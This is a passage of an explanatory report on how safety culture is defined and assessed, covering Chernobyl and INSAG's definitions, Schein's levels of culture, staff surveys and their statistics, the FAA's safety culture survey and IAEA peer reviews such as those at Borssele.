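# Assessing safety culture: surveys, peer reviews and self-assessments, and their use at AI developers

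## What safety culture means and where the idea came from

Safety culture is the set of characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that determines how much priority safety receives. Two nuclear plants can run the same type of reactor from the same manual and still differ in whether a night-shift operator stops a job that looks wrong, and in how the manager treats that operator the next morning. Assessing safety culture means looking for such differences systematically, preferably before an accident reveals them. Nuclear operators and regulators have worked on this since the early 1990s, and the companies that build the most capable AI models are now candidates for the same kind of assessment.

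### Chernobyl and the first use of the term

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986. On 26 April that year, the reactor at the fourth unit of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, was destroyed during a test. Staff were checking whether a turbine, spinning down after its steam supply stopped, could generate enough electricity until the standby diesel generators took over. In August, more than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna to hear Soviet scientists explain what had happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, hosted the meeting, and its panel of outside advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), wrote up the findings the following week.

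The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, traces the accident to human errors and broken rules, whose effects certain features of the reactor amplified. Electrical engineers led the test, which got little scrutiny because people presumed that an electrical test could not affect the reactor's safety. The station's safety group never gave the formal approval that the rules required. On the night of the accident, the operators let the power fall too low, withdrew most of the control rods to raise it again, and switched off protections that might have interrupted the test.

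INSAG identified the "human element" as the root cause. It recommended better training, audits to guard against complacency, and constant awareness among staff of the possible consequences of departing from procedure. It also said that plants should supplement formal procedures with "the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'", used together with "the necessary disciplinary measures". INSAG did not define the phrase, but in this first use it was closely associated with discipline, and the people who seemed to lack a safety culture were operators who broke rules.

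Six years later INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Two Soviet committees had by then described a fault in the control rods. When fully withdrawn rods dropped back into the core to shut the reactor down, they first pushed water out of the lower part of their channels, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction there. Staff at Ignalina, a plant with the same type of reactor, had observed the effect in 1983. The chief engineering organisation announced limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods but never imposed them. Some of the "violations" of 1986 had also broken no rule; running the reactor below 700 megawatts of thermal power, for example, had not been forbidden. INSAG still thought the operators had shown poor judgement, but it now found safety culture deficient "not only at the Chernobyl plant, but throughout the Soviet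 design", operating and regulatory organisations.

The revision is a warning to assessors, because a team that had studied only the control-room staff at Chernobyl in 1985 would have missed the designers who knew about the problem with the rods and left them unchanged. It is also uncomfortable that "poor safety culture" fitted the accident both when operators were considered the main culprits and after designers and regulators were added. INSAG reached both verdicts after the accident, which is much easier than finding the weakness in a plant that is still running.

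### The definition of 1991

By the end of the 1980s many people in the industry used the term, but they did not agree on what it meant or know how to assess it. INSAG addressed both problems in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, whose definition remains the standard one. It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures, "as an overriding priority", that safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance".

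The mention of organisations as well as individuals was an addition. In 1988 INSAG had described safety culture chiefly as the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work affects a plant's safety. Three years later it divided safety culture into a framework, which managers build, and the response of staff who work within it. The framework includes clear lines of responsibility, enough experienced people to do the work without haste, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and incentives that do not reward output alone. The response begins with what INSAG called a questioning attitude, which requires more than following good procedures mechanically. Before starting a safety-related task, a person asks what could go wrong, what the consequences would be, and what to do if a fault occurs.

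"Overriding priority" applies when safety and production conflict. INSAG wanted each operating company to publish a policy that puts nuclear safety first, ahead of output and schedules if necessary. A few pages later, it says more weakly that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives", which most companies could accept without changing anything. The two versions differ in practice only when a delay costs money, so INSAG suggested checking, for example, whether managers tell staff when a restart is late that safety caused the delay and was worth it.

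In the last clause, INSAG asks for attention in proportion to an issue's significance, rather than the greatest possible caution about everything. A plant could hold many meetings about handrails and still fail by this definition if nobody was thinking about the reactor core. The Chernobyl test is the standard example of failure, because its planners gave a dangerous manoeuvre only the attention due to an electrical check. Proportion makes the assessor's job harder, because nobody can say whether an issue gets the attention it warrants without some independent idea of how serious it is. A reactor's safety analysis can supply one, but assessors have less basis for judging where specialists still argue about the hazards themselves.

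### A standard as well as a description

Read literally, the definition implies that a plant where safety is not the overriding priority has no safety culture, rather than a poor one. INSAG used the term this way in 1992, when it wrote of a "lack of safety culture" at Chernobyl. The style of INSAG-4 also supports this reading. It describes good practices in the present tense, as if plants already followed them, so a requirement such as "Adequate resources are devoted to safety" is worded as an observation. INSAG-4 explains that these are the circumstances it seeks to promote.

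Most people now speak more loosely of strong and weak safety cultures, which implies that every organisation has one. The two senses lead to different kinds of assessment. If safety culture is a standard, the assessor compares the organisation with the list of requirements it sets and notes the gaps. An assessor who wants to describe the culture first finds out what people in the organisation believe and do, then asks how safe that is.

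INSAG expected organisations to rate themselves generously and predicted that everyone would respond, "But this is what we do already". Its remedy relied on the proposition that attitudes, though invisible, produce visible signs that assessors can use to test them. An appendix lists about 140 questions, such as whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety, and what a maintenance worker would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. INSAG meant the questions to provoke self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. It gave no data to show that the signs track the attitudes, but nearly every assessment method since has relied on the same proposition.

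The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) added values, morals and norms of acceptable behaviour to the concept, and extended it to ordinary workplace safety as well as nuclear safety. It also specified that the attitudes in question should be "commonly held" and "relatively stable", which excludes passing moods and views held by only a few people. In 2016 the IAEA made a strong safety culture part of its formal safety requirements, in GSR Part 2. These requirements cover every activity that creates radiation risks, including those in hospitals, and oblige senior managers to commission regular assessments of their organisation's safety culture.

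The preferred term in newer work in the field is "culture for safety" rather than "safety culture". This is partly why the IAEA refused a reviewer's request to put "safety culture" in the title of its guide to meeting those requirements, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025). This report uses the August 2025 draft of the guide; the IAEA published the final version in May 2026.

### Schein's three levels

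The newer phrase fits an objection that Edgar Schein, a professor emeritus of management at MIT, prepared for an IAEA meeting a decade earlier. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), Schein argued that only groups have cultures, and safety is not a group. A plant, profession or work crew has a culture, and some of what its members take for granted makes them more or less safe. Schein defined culture as what a group has learned while surviving and holding together. At its core are shared assumptions that have worked for so long that members no longer notice them.

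He distinguished three levels. Artefacts are the surface level, which a visitor can observe in how people behave and what the place feels like. Espoused values are what members say they believe, including the official reasons for their rules. Underlying assumptions are the beliefs that drive behaviour and that nobody thinks to state.

One of Schein's cases, from New York, illustrates all three. The artefact, which an inspector could have seen, was that workers in manholes on a hot day were not wearing their safety glasses. The espoused value was the rule requiring the glasses, which the workers could presumably have recited. When asked why they broke it, they said the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. Schein does not state the underlying assumption, but his remarks on a power company he observed suggest what it was. Employees there wanted to do a job efficiently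 and elegantly, for their own satisfaction as much as for management, and that desire often outweighed the rules. The manhole workers may likewise have assumed that a good worker gets the job done and decides when a rule is in the way.

An inspector who stops at the first level records a violation and recommends retraining. To reach the deeper levels, a consultant Schein knew asks groups of workers, in order, which rules matter in their job, whether it is ever all right to break one, and why it is all right in that case. Answers to the last question reveal the assumption. Schein preferred to ask in groups because the assumptions he was looking for belong to the group.

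His evidence consists of stories from his consulting work. He did not test whether plants with certain assumptions have fewer accidents than others, so the model is best used to sort what an assessor finds.

### Culture and climate

The three levels help distinguish safety culture from safety climate. Schein placed climate at the surface, among the artefacts. Safety climate is what staff say, at one point in time, about how their workplace treats safety, and it is what questionnaires measure. A presentation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summarises a 2009 review by Christian and colleagues, who defined climate as perceptions of things such as management's commitment to safety, supervisors' support and work pressure.

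The manhole crew could have scored well on such a questionnaire. They might have trusted their supervisor and believed that the company cared about their safety. The questionnaire would have missed their assumption about getting the job done, because no standard item covers it and the workers did not think of it as an opinion. Climate can also change quickly, with a new manager or after a bad month, whereas Schein compared the deep assumptions to a skeleton, which changes very slowly.

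Climate still matters. If staff believe that reporting a fault will get them fired, that belief is dangerous whatever the underlying culture, and a survey is a sensible way to detect it. But it is a mistake to publish a "safety culture score" based only on a questionnaire, because the score measures climate, and any conclusion about culture drawn from it is an inference.

### The harmonised model and its ten traits

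By the 2010s the nuclear industry had several lists of what a good safety culture looks like, produced by the IAEA, the US regulator and two industry bodies, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) and the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The lists had similar aims but different structures, so an organisation answerable to several of these bodies had to satisfy each in its own format. After workshops in 2016 and 2017, which brought in other countries and the medical uses of radiation, the IAEA issued a merged version as a working document, *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020). It stays close to WANO's list and has ten traits, divided into 43 more specific attributes.

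| Trait | What it looks like in a healthy organisation |
| --- | --- |
| Individual responsibility | People know the standards, keep to them and feel personally answerable for safety |
| Questioning attitude | People watch for anomalies, distrust a run of success and stop when unsure |
| Communication | Information flows up as freely as down, and leaders give reasons for decisions |
| Leader responsibility | Executives put safety above competing goals in what they fund, reward and do |
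| Decision-making | People establish that an action is safe before they take it |
| Respectful work environment | Colleagues trust one another, and managers invite differing opinions |
| Continuous learning | The organisation trains its people and learns from its own and others' experience |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff report small faults as well as large ones, and managers see that they get fixed |
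| Raising concerns | Staff can speak up without fear of retaliation, and have a confidential channel outside line management |
| Work planning | Planners preserve safety margins and keep procedures accurate |

Some of these traits are easy to recognise in an event. At Chernobyl, when the operators could not bring the reactor back to the planned power level, they changed the test on the spot and carried on. INSAG-7 faults them because they "did not stop and think", which is a failure of the questioning attitude. Other traits, such as trust throughout the organisation, are much harder to observe. No list of this kind can name the tacit assumptions of a particular group, which differ from place to place. Schein complained that the items on safety culture lists "are too general to help me or motivate me". The harmonised model comes with a recommendation that each industry adapt it, which partly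 addresses his complaint.

They also insisted that the model is "not a behavioural code or checklist". That may be hard to sustain, because the agency intended the model to supply criteria for its own independent assessments of safety culture, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. The traits have since moved into the appendix of the new safety guide, where the old ambiguity reappears. The introduction to the IAEA draft describes them as traits that "are present" in organisations with a strong safety culture, but the appendix describes them as traits that "should be present".

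### Five methods and a disagreement

Assessors have five main methods. In a questionnaire, staff rate how far they agree with statements about safety at work, and assessors turn the answers into scores. In a peer review, experienced people from similar organisations visit and compare what they see with agreed standards. World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026) describes a 16-day review of a South Korean reactor by a team with experts from eight countries. In behavioural observation, assessors watch people at work, including in meetings, and record what they do. Indicators are quantities, such as unplanned shutdowns or overdue repairs, that an organisation tracks over time as signs of how safe it is. In a self-assessment, the organisation's own people study its culture. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) sets out a method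 that combines documents, questionnaires, interviews, observations and focus groups.

The agency recommends using several methods together, and hardly anyone objects to that. People disagree about what an assessment can find, and the manhole crew illustrates their differences. Those who favour measurement would survey this crew and every other, because numbers allow comparison and reveal a decline that no single visitor would notice. Others put more faith in outsiders with long experience of the work, who would see the bare faces for themselves and have no reason to excuse them. A third group thinks both methods would miss the reason for the behaviour, and would help the crew and its colleagues work out their own assumptions without giving anyone a score.

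Some people also doubt that safety culture exists as something to assess, and Schein came close to this view. He thought it dubious to credit a whole organisation with one set of assumptions about safety when its executives think about money, its engineers about designing human error out of the system, and its operators about the unexpected problems of the day. The dangers, he wrote, "derive from the work itself". On that view, an assessor looking at the manhole case should examine the job, starting with the glasses.

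## The case for measuring culture with staff surveys

Employees usually know how their workplace treats safety. They have seen what happened to a colleague who stopped a job, and whether the supervisor still cared about procedure when a delivery was late. Advocates of surveys argue that colleagues come to share these perceptions, so an assessor can sample and score them, compare the scores between units and track them from year to year. The scores measure safety climate, and careful advocates do not claim that they capture the whole culture.

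### Zohar's factories

Dov Zohar, an Israeli organisational psychologist, tested the idea in 1980. He wrote a questionnaire of 40 statements about how much safe conduct seemed to matter at work, and gave it to employees of 20 industrial organisations in Israel, from a range of industries. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, quote his definition of safety climate as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment". "Molar" means concerning the workplace as a whole, rather than one machine or one rule.

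The statements covered several dimensions, the field's term for the separate topics that make up a climate. Workers' perceptions of management were one of the two dimensions that most affected a factory's score.

Zohar found that employees of the same company tended to agree, so the company's average described something they shared. Companies with better average climate scores also tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. This check is valuable because the inspectors' judgements came from outside the questionnaire, but it is modest evidence. Twenty companies is a small sample for a correlation, an energetic safety officer could have impressed both workers and inspectors, and a programme that inspectors judge effective may not reduce accidents.

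Two decades later, Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, studied teams instead of whole companies. He surveyed 53 work groups at one manufacturing company about their supervisors' practices instead of company policy. Members of a group tended to agree, but the groups differed from one another despite having the same management. Zohar and Luria (2005) studied company and group climates together and again found differences between groups in the same organisation. A single score for a company can therefore be an average of several climates, so an assessor needs to know which supervisor's team each answer came from.

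### Making a survey

A survey starts from a list of topics. Beus et al. (2019) identified seven signs of how highly a workplace prioritizes safety: leaders' commitment, communication, training, co-workers' practices, equipment and housekeeping, staff involvement, and rewards. Designers write statements on each topic, or borrow them from older questionnaires, until they have far more than they need. Ghahramani (2015), working with six manufacturing companies in Iran, screened a pool of statements down to 71 and found that 59 had good content validity, meaning they covered the intended subject. After analysing the workers' answers, Ghahramani cut the list to 45.

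Staff usually rate each statement from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Designers word some statements negatively, so that anyone who ticks the same box throughout gives contradictory answers, and they reverse those scores before adding up the results. Translated surveys also need checking for shifts in meaning. Deilkås and Hofoss (2008), in *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, did this with back-translation, in which a translator turns the new version back into the original language. A pilot with a small group of staff then shows which statements confuse people and which get the same answer from everybody.

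The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together. Suppose that people who say their supervisor listens also tend to say that the supervisor praises careful work, while their answers about equipment follow a different pattern. The analysis will place the supervisor statements on one factor and the equipment statements on another. Each statement has a loading, which measures how closely it follows its factor, and designers usually drop statements with weak loadings. Designers can derive the groups from the data (exploratory analysis) or fix them beforehand and test how well the answers fit (confirmatory analysis). In *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations*, Curcuruto used both on data from 880 participants at four large companies in Italy and arrived at 60 statements in eight dimensions. Factor analysis cannot reveal a topic that the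 designers left out, because it only sorts the statements already in the survey.

Designers also check whether the statements within a dimension give consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score).

If the answers to different statements are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one statement highly rate all of them highly, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.70.

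Alpha rises with the number of statements, so a long questionnaire can look reliable even when its statements are only weakly correlated. If all the statements have equal variance and the average correlation between them is only 0.15, six statements have an alpha of 0.51 and forty have an alpha of 0.88. A high alpha also does not show what the statements measure, since a set of questions about the canteen could have an equally high alpha.

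Showing that a scale measures safety climate requires comparing its scores with other measures. Hahn and Murphy (2008) did this for a six-item scale in health care and nuclear energy. They checked whether scores were related to relevant factors, such as safety policies and safety performance, and distinct from irrelevant ones, such as people's general mood. They also cited a 2004 review that found few safety climate questionnaires had this kind of evidence.

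Surveys depend on staff answering truthfully, and those who most fear their manager have the most to lose if the manager can trace their answers. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between sending everyone the same anonymous link and sending personal links. People may be franker with a shared link, but nobody can send reminders only to those who have not replied, and one person can answer many times. Personal links solve both problems but create a file of identifiable answers that someone has to protect. With either method, results for groups of fewer than about seven people can show who said what. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, has a university handle the answers to its surveys and then tests the results in workshops.

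### Averages and agreement

The assessor combines the answers into a score for each group. Suppose five people on a day shift and five on a night shift rate the statement that their supervisor puts safety before output.

| | Day shift | Night shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Variance | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Agreement | 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.90 | 1 − 3.2/2 = −0.60, reported as 0 |

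The bottom row shows the within-group agreement index, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed variance to the variance expected from random answers. On a five-point scale, the variance would be 2 if people chose each answer equally often. The day shift's answers vary far less than that, so its score of 3.8 fairly summarizes a shared view. The night shift's answers vary more than random ones would.

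The night shift's average of 3.8 matches nobody's view. Three people are entirely satisfied with the supervisor and one is entirely dissatisfied. The dissatisfied person may have a private grudge, or may be the only member of the shift who has ever refused an order. The questionnaire cannot settle which, but the low agreement gives the assessor a reason to find out. Reporting −0.60 as 0 loses information, because it makes a team divided into camps look the same as a team that answered carelessly.

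Researchers often require agreement of about 0.70 before they treat an average as a team's climate. This threshold is easier to pass than it looks, because they compare the variance in the team's answers with the variance that random answers would produce. People who fill in workplace surveys tend to pick 4 out of politeness or caution, and if everyone does so, the variance will be small even when they have never formed a common view.

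Agreement among staff can itself be a finding. Researchers distinguish the level of a climate, which is its average score, from its strength, which is how far people agree. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, another study by Zohar and Luria, linked both to how supervisors habitually handle situations. The level was higher where supervisors habitually gave priority to safety. Strength depended on how simple their habits were and how much they varied between situations. A team with a low but strong climate probably has a supervisor who consistently gives safety low priority. In a team with a weak climate, people may have seen the supervisor do different things on different days.

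### The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire

Hospitals have some of the best-documented surveys of this kind. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is derived from a questionnaire for airline crews, which researchers created after finding that most airline accidents involved failures of teamwork, communication, leadership or speaking up. A team based at the University of Texas kept the quarter of the airline items that worked in medicine and wrote more than 100 new ones. Through pilot studies at four American critical care sites, the team identified 40 items covering six dimensions: teamwork climate, safety climate, perceptions of management, job satisfaction, working conditions and stress recognition. It kept another 20 items because hospital managers found the answers interesting.

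*The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) reported results from 203 clinical areas, such as intensive care units and operating theatres, in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Staff returned 10,843 of the 16,184 questionnaires, a response rate of 67%. One in five respondents said it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. That share ranged from zero in some clinical areas to half in others, so the overall figure alone would not have shown a hospital manager which areas had the problem.

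Sexton and colleagues used the same data to test whether the six dimensions held both among individuals and among clinical areas, and had to drop ten of the 40 items to get a satisfactory fit on most measures. The typical gap between the model and the data was 0.04 for individuals, well within the recommended limit of 0.10, but 0.17 for clinical areas. The dimensions therefore described differences between people better than differences between units, although the questionnaire is mainly used to compare units. The researchers acknowledged that further refinement could improve this. They estimated overall reliability at 0.90, using a coefficient that, unlike alpha, does not assume that every item reflects its dimension equally well.

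The questionnaire ended by asking for three recommendations to improve patient safety, which also gave its designers a rough check on how respondents understood its statements. Staff in intensive care units with poor teamwork scores wrote more often that communication needed to improve. This suggests that respondents understood the statements as intended, though the comments came from the same people as the scores.

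Bryan Sexton, the lead researcher, has since moved to a much shorter instrument. *Psychological Safety Culture Survey* (Sexton, 2025) describes six items on whether staff can speak up, ask questions and discuss errors, plus one on local leadership and one on learning. The six include "In this work setting, it is difficult to discuss errors" and "My suggestions about quality would be acted upon if I expressed them to management". Alpha for the six is 0.80, which with so few items implies a respectable average correlation of about 0.4 between them.

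Hospitals can compare their survey results with published benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of staff who disagreed that it was difficult to speak up, so higher percentages are better.

| | Lowest tenth is below | Median | Highest tenth is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole facilities | 49.8% | 62.0% | 72.8% |
| Work settings within them | 34.8% | 62.5% | 85.7% |

Scores differ much less between facilities than between the work settings inside them, as with Zohar's work groups. Some of the variation between work settings is due to chance. If 62% of staff everywhere would give the good answer, the scores of units with ten respondents each would still have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with the 20 points that Sexton reports for work settings. A manager who visits the lowest-scoring ward every year will therefore sometimes choose one that came last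 by chance.

A benchmark also shows only how a hospital compares with its peers, so a hospital can match them and still have a problem. At the median facility, 38% of staff did not disagree that speaking up was difficult.

### The Federal Aviation Administration survey

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines, surveys its own safety staff. The first survey, in late 2019, came after two Boeing 737 Max crashes and covered the roughly 7,000 people in the FAA's Aviation Safety organisation, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022). Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to follow the results, and required the FAA to repeat the survey every year until 2031. The law, which the report reproduces, comes close to Zohar's idea of climate by calling for a survey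 of all employees to determine their "collective opinion" of the organisation's safety culture.

For its 2022 assessment, the FAA bought a general questionnaire about organisational culture and added 13 questions, most of them about reporting safety concerns. Only 30% of staff responded. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reports that some staff found the questionnaire long and could not see how it related to their jobs. The FAA then asked its own researchers for a survey based on the IAEA's ten traits.

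Worthington and colleagues collected more than 700 items from existing questionnaires and sorted them by trait. They removed those that matched nothing in the IAEA's model, which left about 300. Outside specialists rated from 0 to 100 how well each item measured its attribute, and the team dropped those that averaged below 70, leaving 146. Representatives of the FAA's divisions then judged whether their colleagues could understand and answer the items, and 75 remained after this review.

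| Trait | A statement from the survey | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questioning attitude | "Individuals feel free to stop work when uncertain." | IAEA questionnaire |
| Leader responsibility | "Leaders place safety before production." | Nordic workplace safety questionnaire |
| Continuous learning | "[Organization] uses information from past experiences to improve safety." | NASA survey |
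| Problem identification and resolution | "Reported safety issues are investigated thoroughly." | NRC staff survey |
| Raising concerns | "I feel comfortable reporting a safety concern/incident to my manager." | Earlier FAA assessment |

To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each employee two randomly chosen items per trait. They invited 7,734 people in late 2023 and kept 2,879 responses, a rate of 37.2%. The median time to finish was 7.6 minutes. An outside contractor collected the answers and gave results to the FAA only for groups of at least eight.

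The FAA has not published scores for the traits. Its officials told the National Academies that staff followed standards, showed commitment to safety in their work and felt able to speak up without fear of retribution. They saw room for improvement in how leaders explained decisions, how the organisation shared lessons, and how visibly senior leaders set an example. According to the FAA's *2024 AVS Safety Culture Assessment DMP* (2025), the agency is also withholding the data from its 2024 survey, which had fewer than 3,000 participants, because publishing employees' opinions could put them at risk. This secrecy encourages honest answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the FAA's analysis.

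The response rate is a more serious weakness. If 80% of respondents agreed with a statement, a 37% response rate would mean that the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 30%, if every non-respondent disagreed, to 93%, if they all agreed. At the US nuclear regulator, where 70% or more of staff usually respond to such surveys, the range would be 56% to 86%. The extremes are unlikely in both cases, but people who distrust their managers may well be less inclined to reply, which would make the published figure too favourable. The job roles of the FAA's respondents roughly matched those of its workforce, but this does not show that their views did.

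The short format also prevented Worthington and colleagues from running a factor analysis, because nobody answered all 75 items. They therefore do not know whether employees see the ten traits as distinct, and they recommended giving everyone the full set next time. A separate FAA questionnaire for aircraft maintenance has had some of this testing, using FAA data from 987 people in five organisations. For some attributes, such as how the organisation resolves safety problems, more than 20% of answers were neutral or more than 10% were "don't know". Staff may have been afraid to answer, or may never have seen what happens to a report after they file it, and an interviewer could find out which in a few minutes.

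Respondents also rated the survey itself, and found it easy to use, with an average rating of 4.33 out of 5. Their agreement that managers would make meaningful improvements because of the results averaged 2.67, below the midpoint. The question about managers was meant as feedback on the questionnaire, but it is also one of the few available measures of how these employees see their leaders.

One of the main attractions of surveys is that they can track culture over time, but the FAA has barely begun to do this because it changed questionnaires between 2022 and 2023. The researchers did keep a set of items about voluntary reporting word for word, since small changes in wording can shift the answers. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026) reports that the agency has now adopted the IAEA's model for its assessments, which should make later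 years easier to compare.

### Whether perceptions are only opinions

One objection is that survey results record what staff think, and staff can be wrong about how safe they are. Averaging many mistaken opinions does not correct them. The National Academies' committee supported the FAA's new survey but repeated an earlier committee's judgement that the metrics are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". It saw the main benefit in the conversations that the results start.

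Defenders of surveys respond first that a good item has employees describe their workplace. Griffin and Curcuruto, in a review of safety climate research, distinguish perceptions of the workplace from personal attitudes. Employees responding to "Leaders place safety before production" are meant to report what they have seen, and if forty people who work for the same manager give the same report, it is reasonable to take it seriously. In practice, some surveys mix the two. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, for example, also includes items on attitudes such as job satisfaction.

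Their more important reply is that shared perceptions guide behaviour. Zohar (2014) argues that people use perceived priorities to work out which behaviour their workplace will reward. Written policies are little help, because nearly all of them put safety first. New employees watch what the supervisor praises, overlooks and punishes, and compare notes with colleagues. If they conclude that they will get into trouble for finishing a job late but not for skipping a check, they will skip checks, even if the supervisor never intended it. On this account, perceptions are worth measuring even when they are mistaken, because people act on them.

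Zohar tested part of this argument in an experiment with supervisors. Over 12 weeks, each supervisor in the experimental group received feedback on the messages workers had picked up from their latest conversation with him or her, based on reports from seven to nine workers. The control group received no feedback. Workers completed questionnaires eight weeks before and eight weeks after the intervention. Safety climate, safety behaviour, teamwork and scores from separate safety audits all changed significantly in the experimental group, while only safety behaviour changed in the control group.

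The audit scores are the experiment's best evidence because they did not depend on the questionnaire. The behavioural result is harder to interpret because the control group's behaviour changed. The experiment also changed what supervisors said, which might have affected workers' conduct directly, without changing their shared view of priorities. Still, it shows that a climate score can respond within months to something a company can change, and that an independent measure can change with it. A separate, large literature examines whether higher scores mean fewer accidents.

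The defenders' reply is strongest for dangers that depend on what staff expect from each other and their managers, such as skipped checks and unreported faults. It is weaker for hazards staff do not know about, such as the control-rod fault at Chernobyl.

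## The case for peer review, observation and indicators

People who have worked at the same plant for years stop noticing a good deal, and they cannot report in a survey what they no longer notice. Many operators and regulators therefore trust experienced visitors more than surveys. They rely on INSAG's proposition that attitudes to safety produce visible signs in how people work and in the records they keep. Someone who has run a similar plant should be able to recognise those signs, and an agreed standard should keep the verdict from depending on one visitor's personal preferences.

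Audits are a good example of what experience adds. Anyone can check that a plant has an audit programme, that the auditors filed their reports and that the resulting actions were closed. Reviewers who follow the IAEA's *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994) also find out whether staff think the auditors are technically competent, whether managers explain the audit and make time for it themselves, and whether people argue about the findings before accepting them, all of which could differ between plants with identical audit files.

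### From INSAG's questions to ASCOT and its successors

Soon after INSAG published its questions for self-examination, people began to ask whether anyone could assess a particular organisation's safety culture. The IAEA responded by offering visits from an Assessment of Safety Culture in Organizations Team, or ASCOT.

The ASCOT guidelines kept INSAG's questions and added follow-up questions to each, along with signs that would count in the organisation's favour. For instance, INSAG had asked whether the national regulator had a predictable way of handling issues that involved both safety and cost. ASCOT reviewers would then ask whether the regulator could halt production on its own authority, and whether it had ever done so. The guidelines also reworded a few of INSAG's questions that seemed to promote the IAEA's own services.

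A stand-alone review took three experts one week. They began at the regulator and the company's headquarters, because both set limits the plant had to work within. They then spent two to two and a half days at the plant, where they walked round looking for leaks, poor lighting, rubbish, missing hard hats and inattentive control-room staff, and went through the log-books and lists of outstanding defects. Most of their conclusions came from the interviews that followed. They gave no scores, and the report stayed confidential until the host country released it.

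The IAEA acknowledged that reviewers had only a few days to find tangible evidence of something intangible, could not ask all the questions in that time, and would often be unable to trace a fact to a single attitude. For example, a long list of unrepaired defects might reflect indifference, a shortage of fitters, or a workforce that is unusually good at reporting defects.

In 2008 the IAEA published guidelines for a more thorough service, the Safety Culture Assessment Review Team (SCART), with more reviewers and two weeks on site. The IAEA's *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines* (2016) replaced the 2008 guidelines. The IAEA has sent Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) to nuclear plants since 1982 to review operations, maintenance, radiation protection and other practical matters, and an independent safety culture assessment can now be part of the same visit.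 The IAEA (2021) says it has given safety culture more attention in these missions since the 2011 Fukushima accident.

### An assessment at Borssele

The first combined mission went to Borssele, a Dutch nuclear plant run by EPZ, in September 2014. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ* covers the visit and two follow-ups. It includes little about the assessors' daily routine, but the *SCART Guidelines* describe how IAEA teams worked under the earlier system. Together, the two documents give a fairly full account.

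The IAEA conducts these reviews only by invitation. The Dutch regulator requested the operational review, and EPZ asked for the safety culture assessment to run alongside it. Under SCART, IAEA staff visited the plant six to twelve months before the main visit to explain the method, agree on a timetable and decide with the plant whether to survey its staff in advance.

Borssele's reviewers came from ten countries and the IAEA's staff, and had about 370 years of combined nuclear experience. SCART teams had to include at least two behavioural scientists, because long experience in the industry does not make someone good at interpreting what people say about their work. They could not include anyone from the host country. The IAEA's *ISCA review mission* requires at least two safety culture experts for the current service.

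About two months before a SCART visit, the plant sent the team its organisation charts, business plan, safety policy and any earlier assessments. These documents mostly record what the organisation wants people to believe about it. They are useful because reviewers can compare them with what they later hear and see.

Interviews were SCART's main source of evidence. Each lasted up to an hour, and reviewers promised confidentiality. At least half of the interviewees came from operations and maintenance. Reviewers asked for opinions and for incidents, such as a time when safety conflicted with cost and what managers did about it. They interviewed senior managers last so that they could raise the problems other staff had described.

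At Borssele the team also held focus groups (guided group discussions) with people from every department and level. Focus groups suit Schein's view of culture and let people correct each other, but a junior employee may say less in front of colleagues than in private. The team gave all staff a questionnaire and watched shift handovers, meetings and jobs in progress. It could also draw on the daily findings of colleagues reviewing maintenance, emergency planning and the rest of the plant's operations, which is the main advantage of combining the two missions.

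#### Turning evidence into findings

Reviewers can easily talk each other into a conclusion, and the SCART guidelines set out an elaborate procedure to guard against this. At the afternoon meeting, reviewers shared facts but not opinions. Each of them then separately rated the plant from 1 to 9 on whichever of 37 attributes were under review, and wrote comments. The team leader presented the ratings and their median the next morning. Suppose four reviewers rate the open reporting of errors at 7, 7, 7 and 2. The median is 7, which would normally count as a strength. But a gap of four points or more obliged the team to find out why its members disagreed, and perhaps to gather more evidence. In this example, the reviewer who gave the 2 may have met the only crew that had got into trouble for reporting an error.

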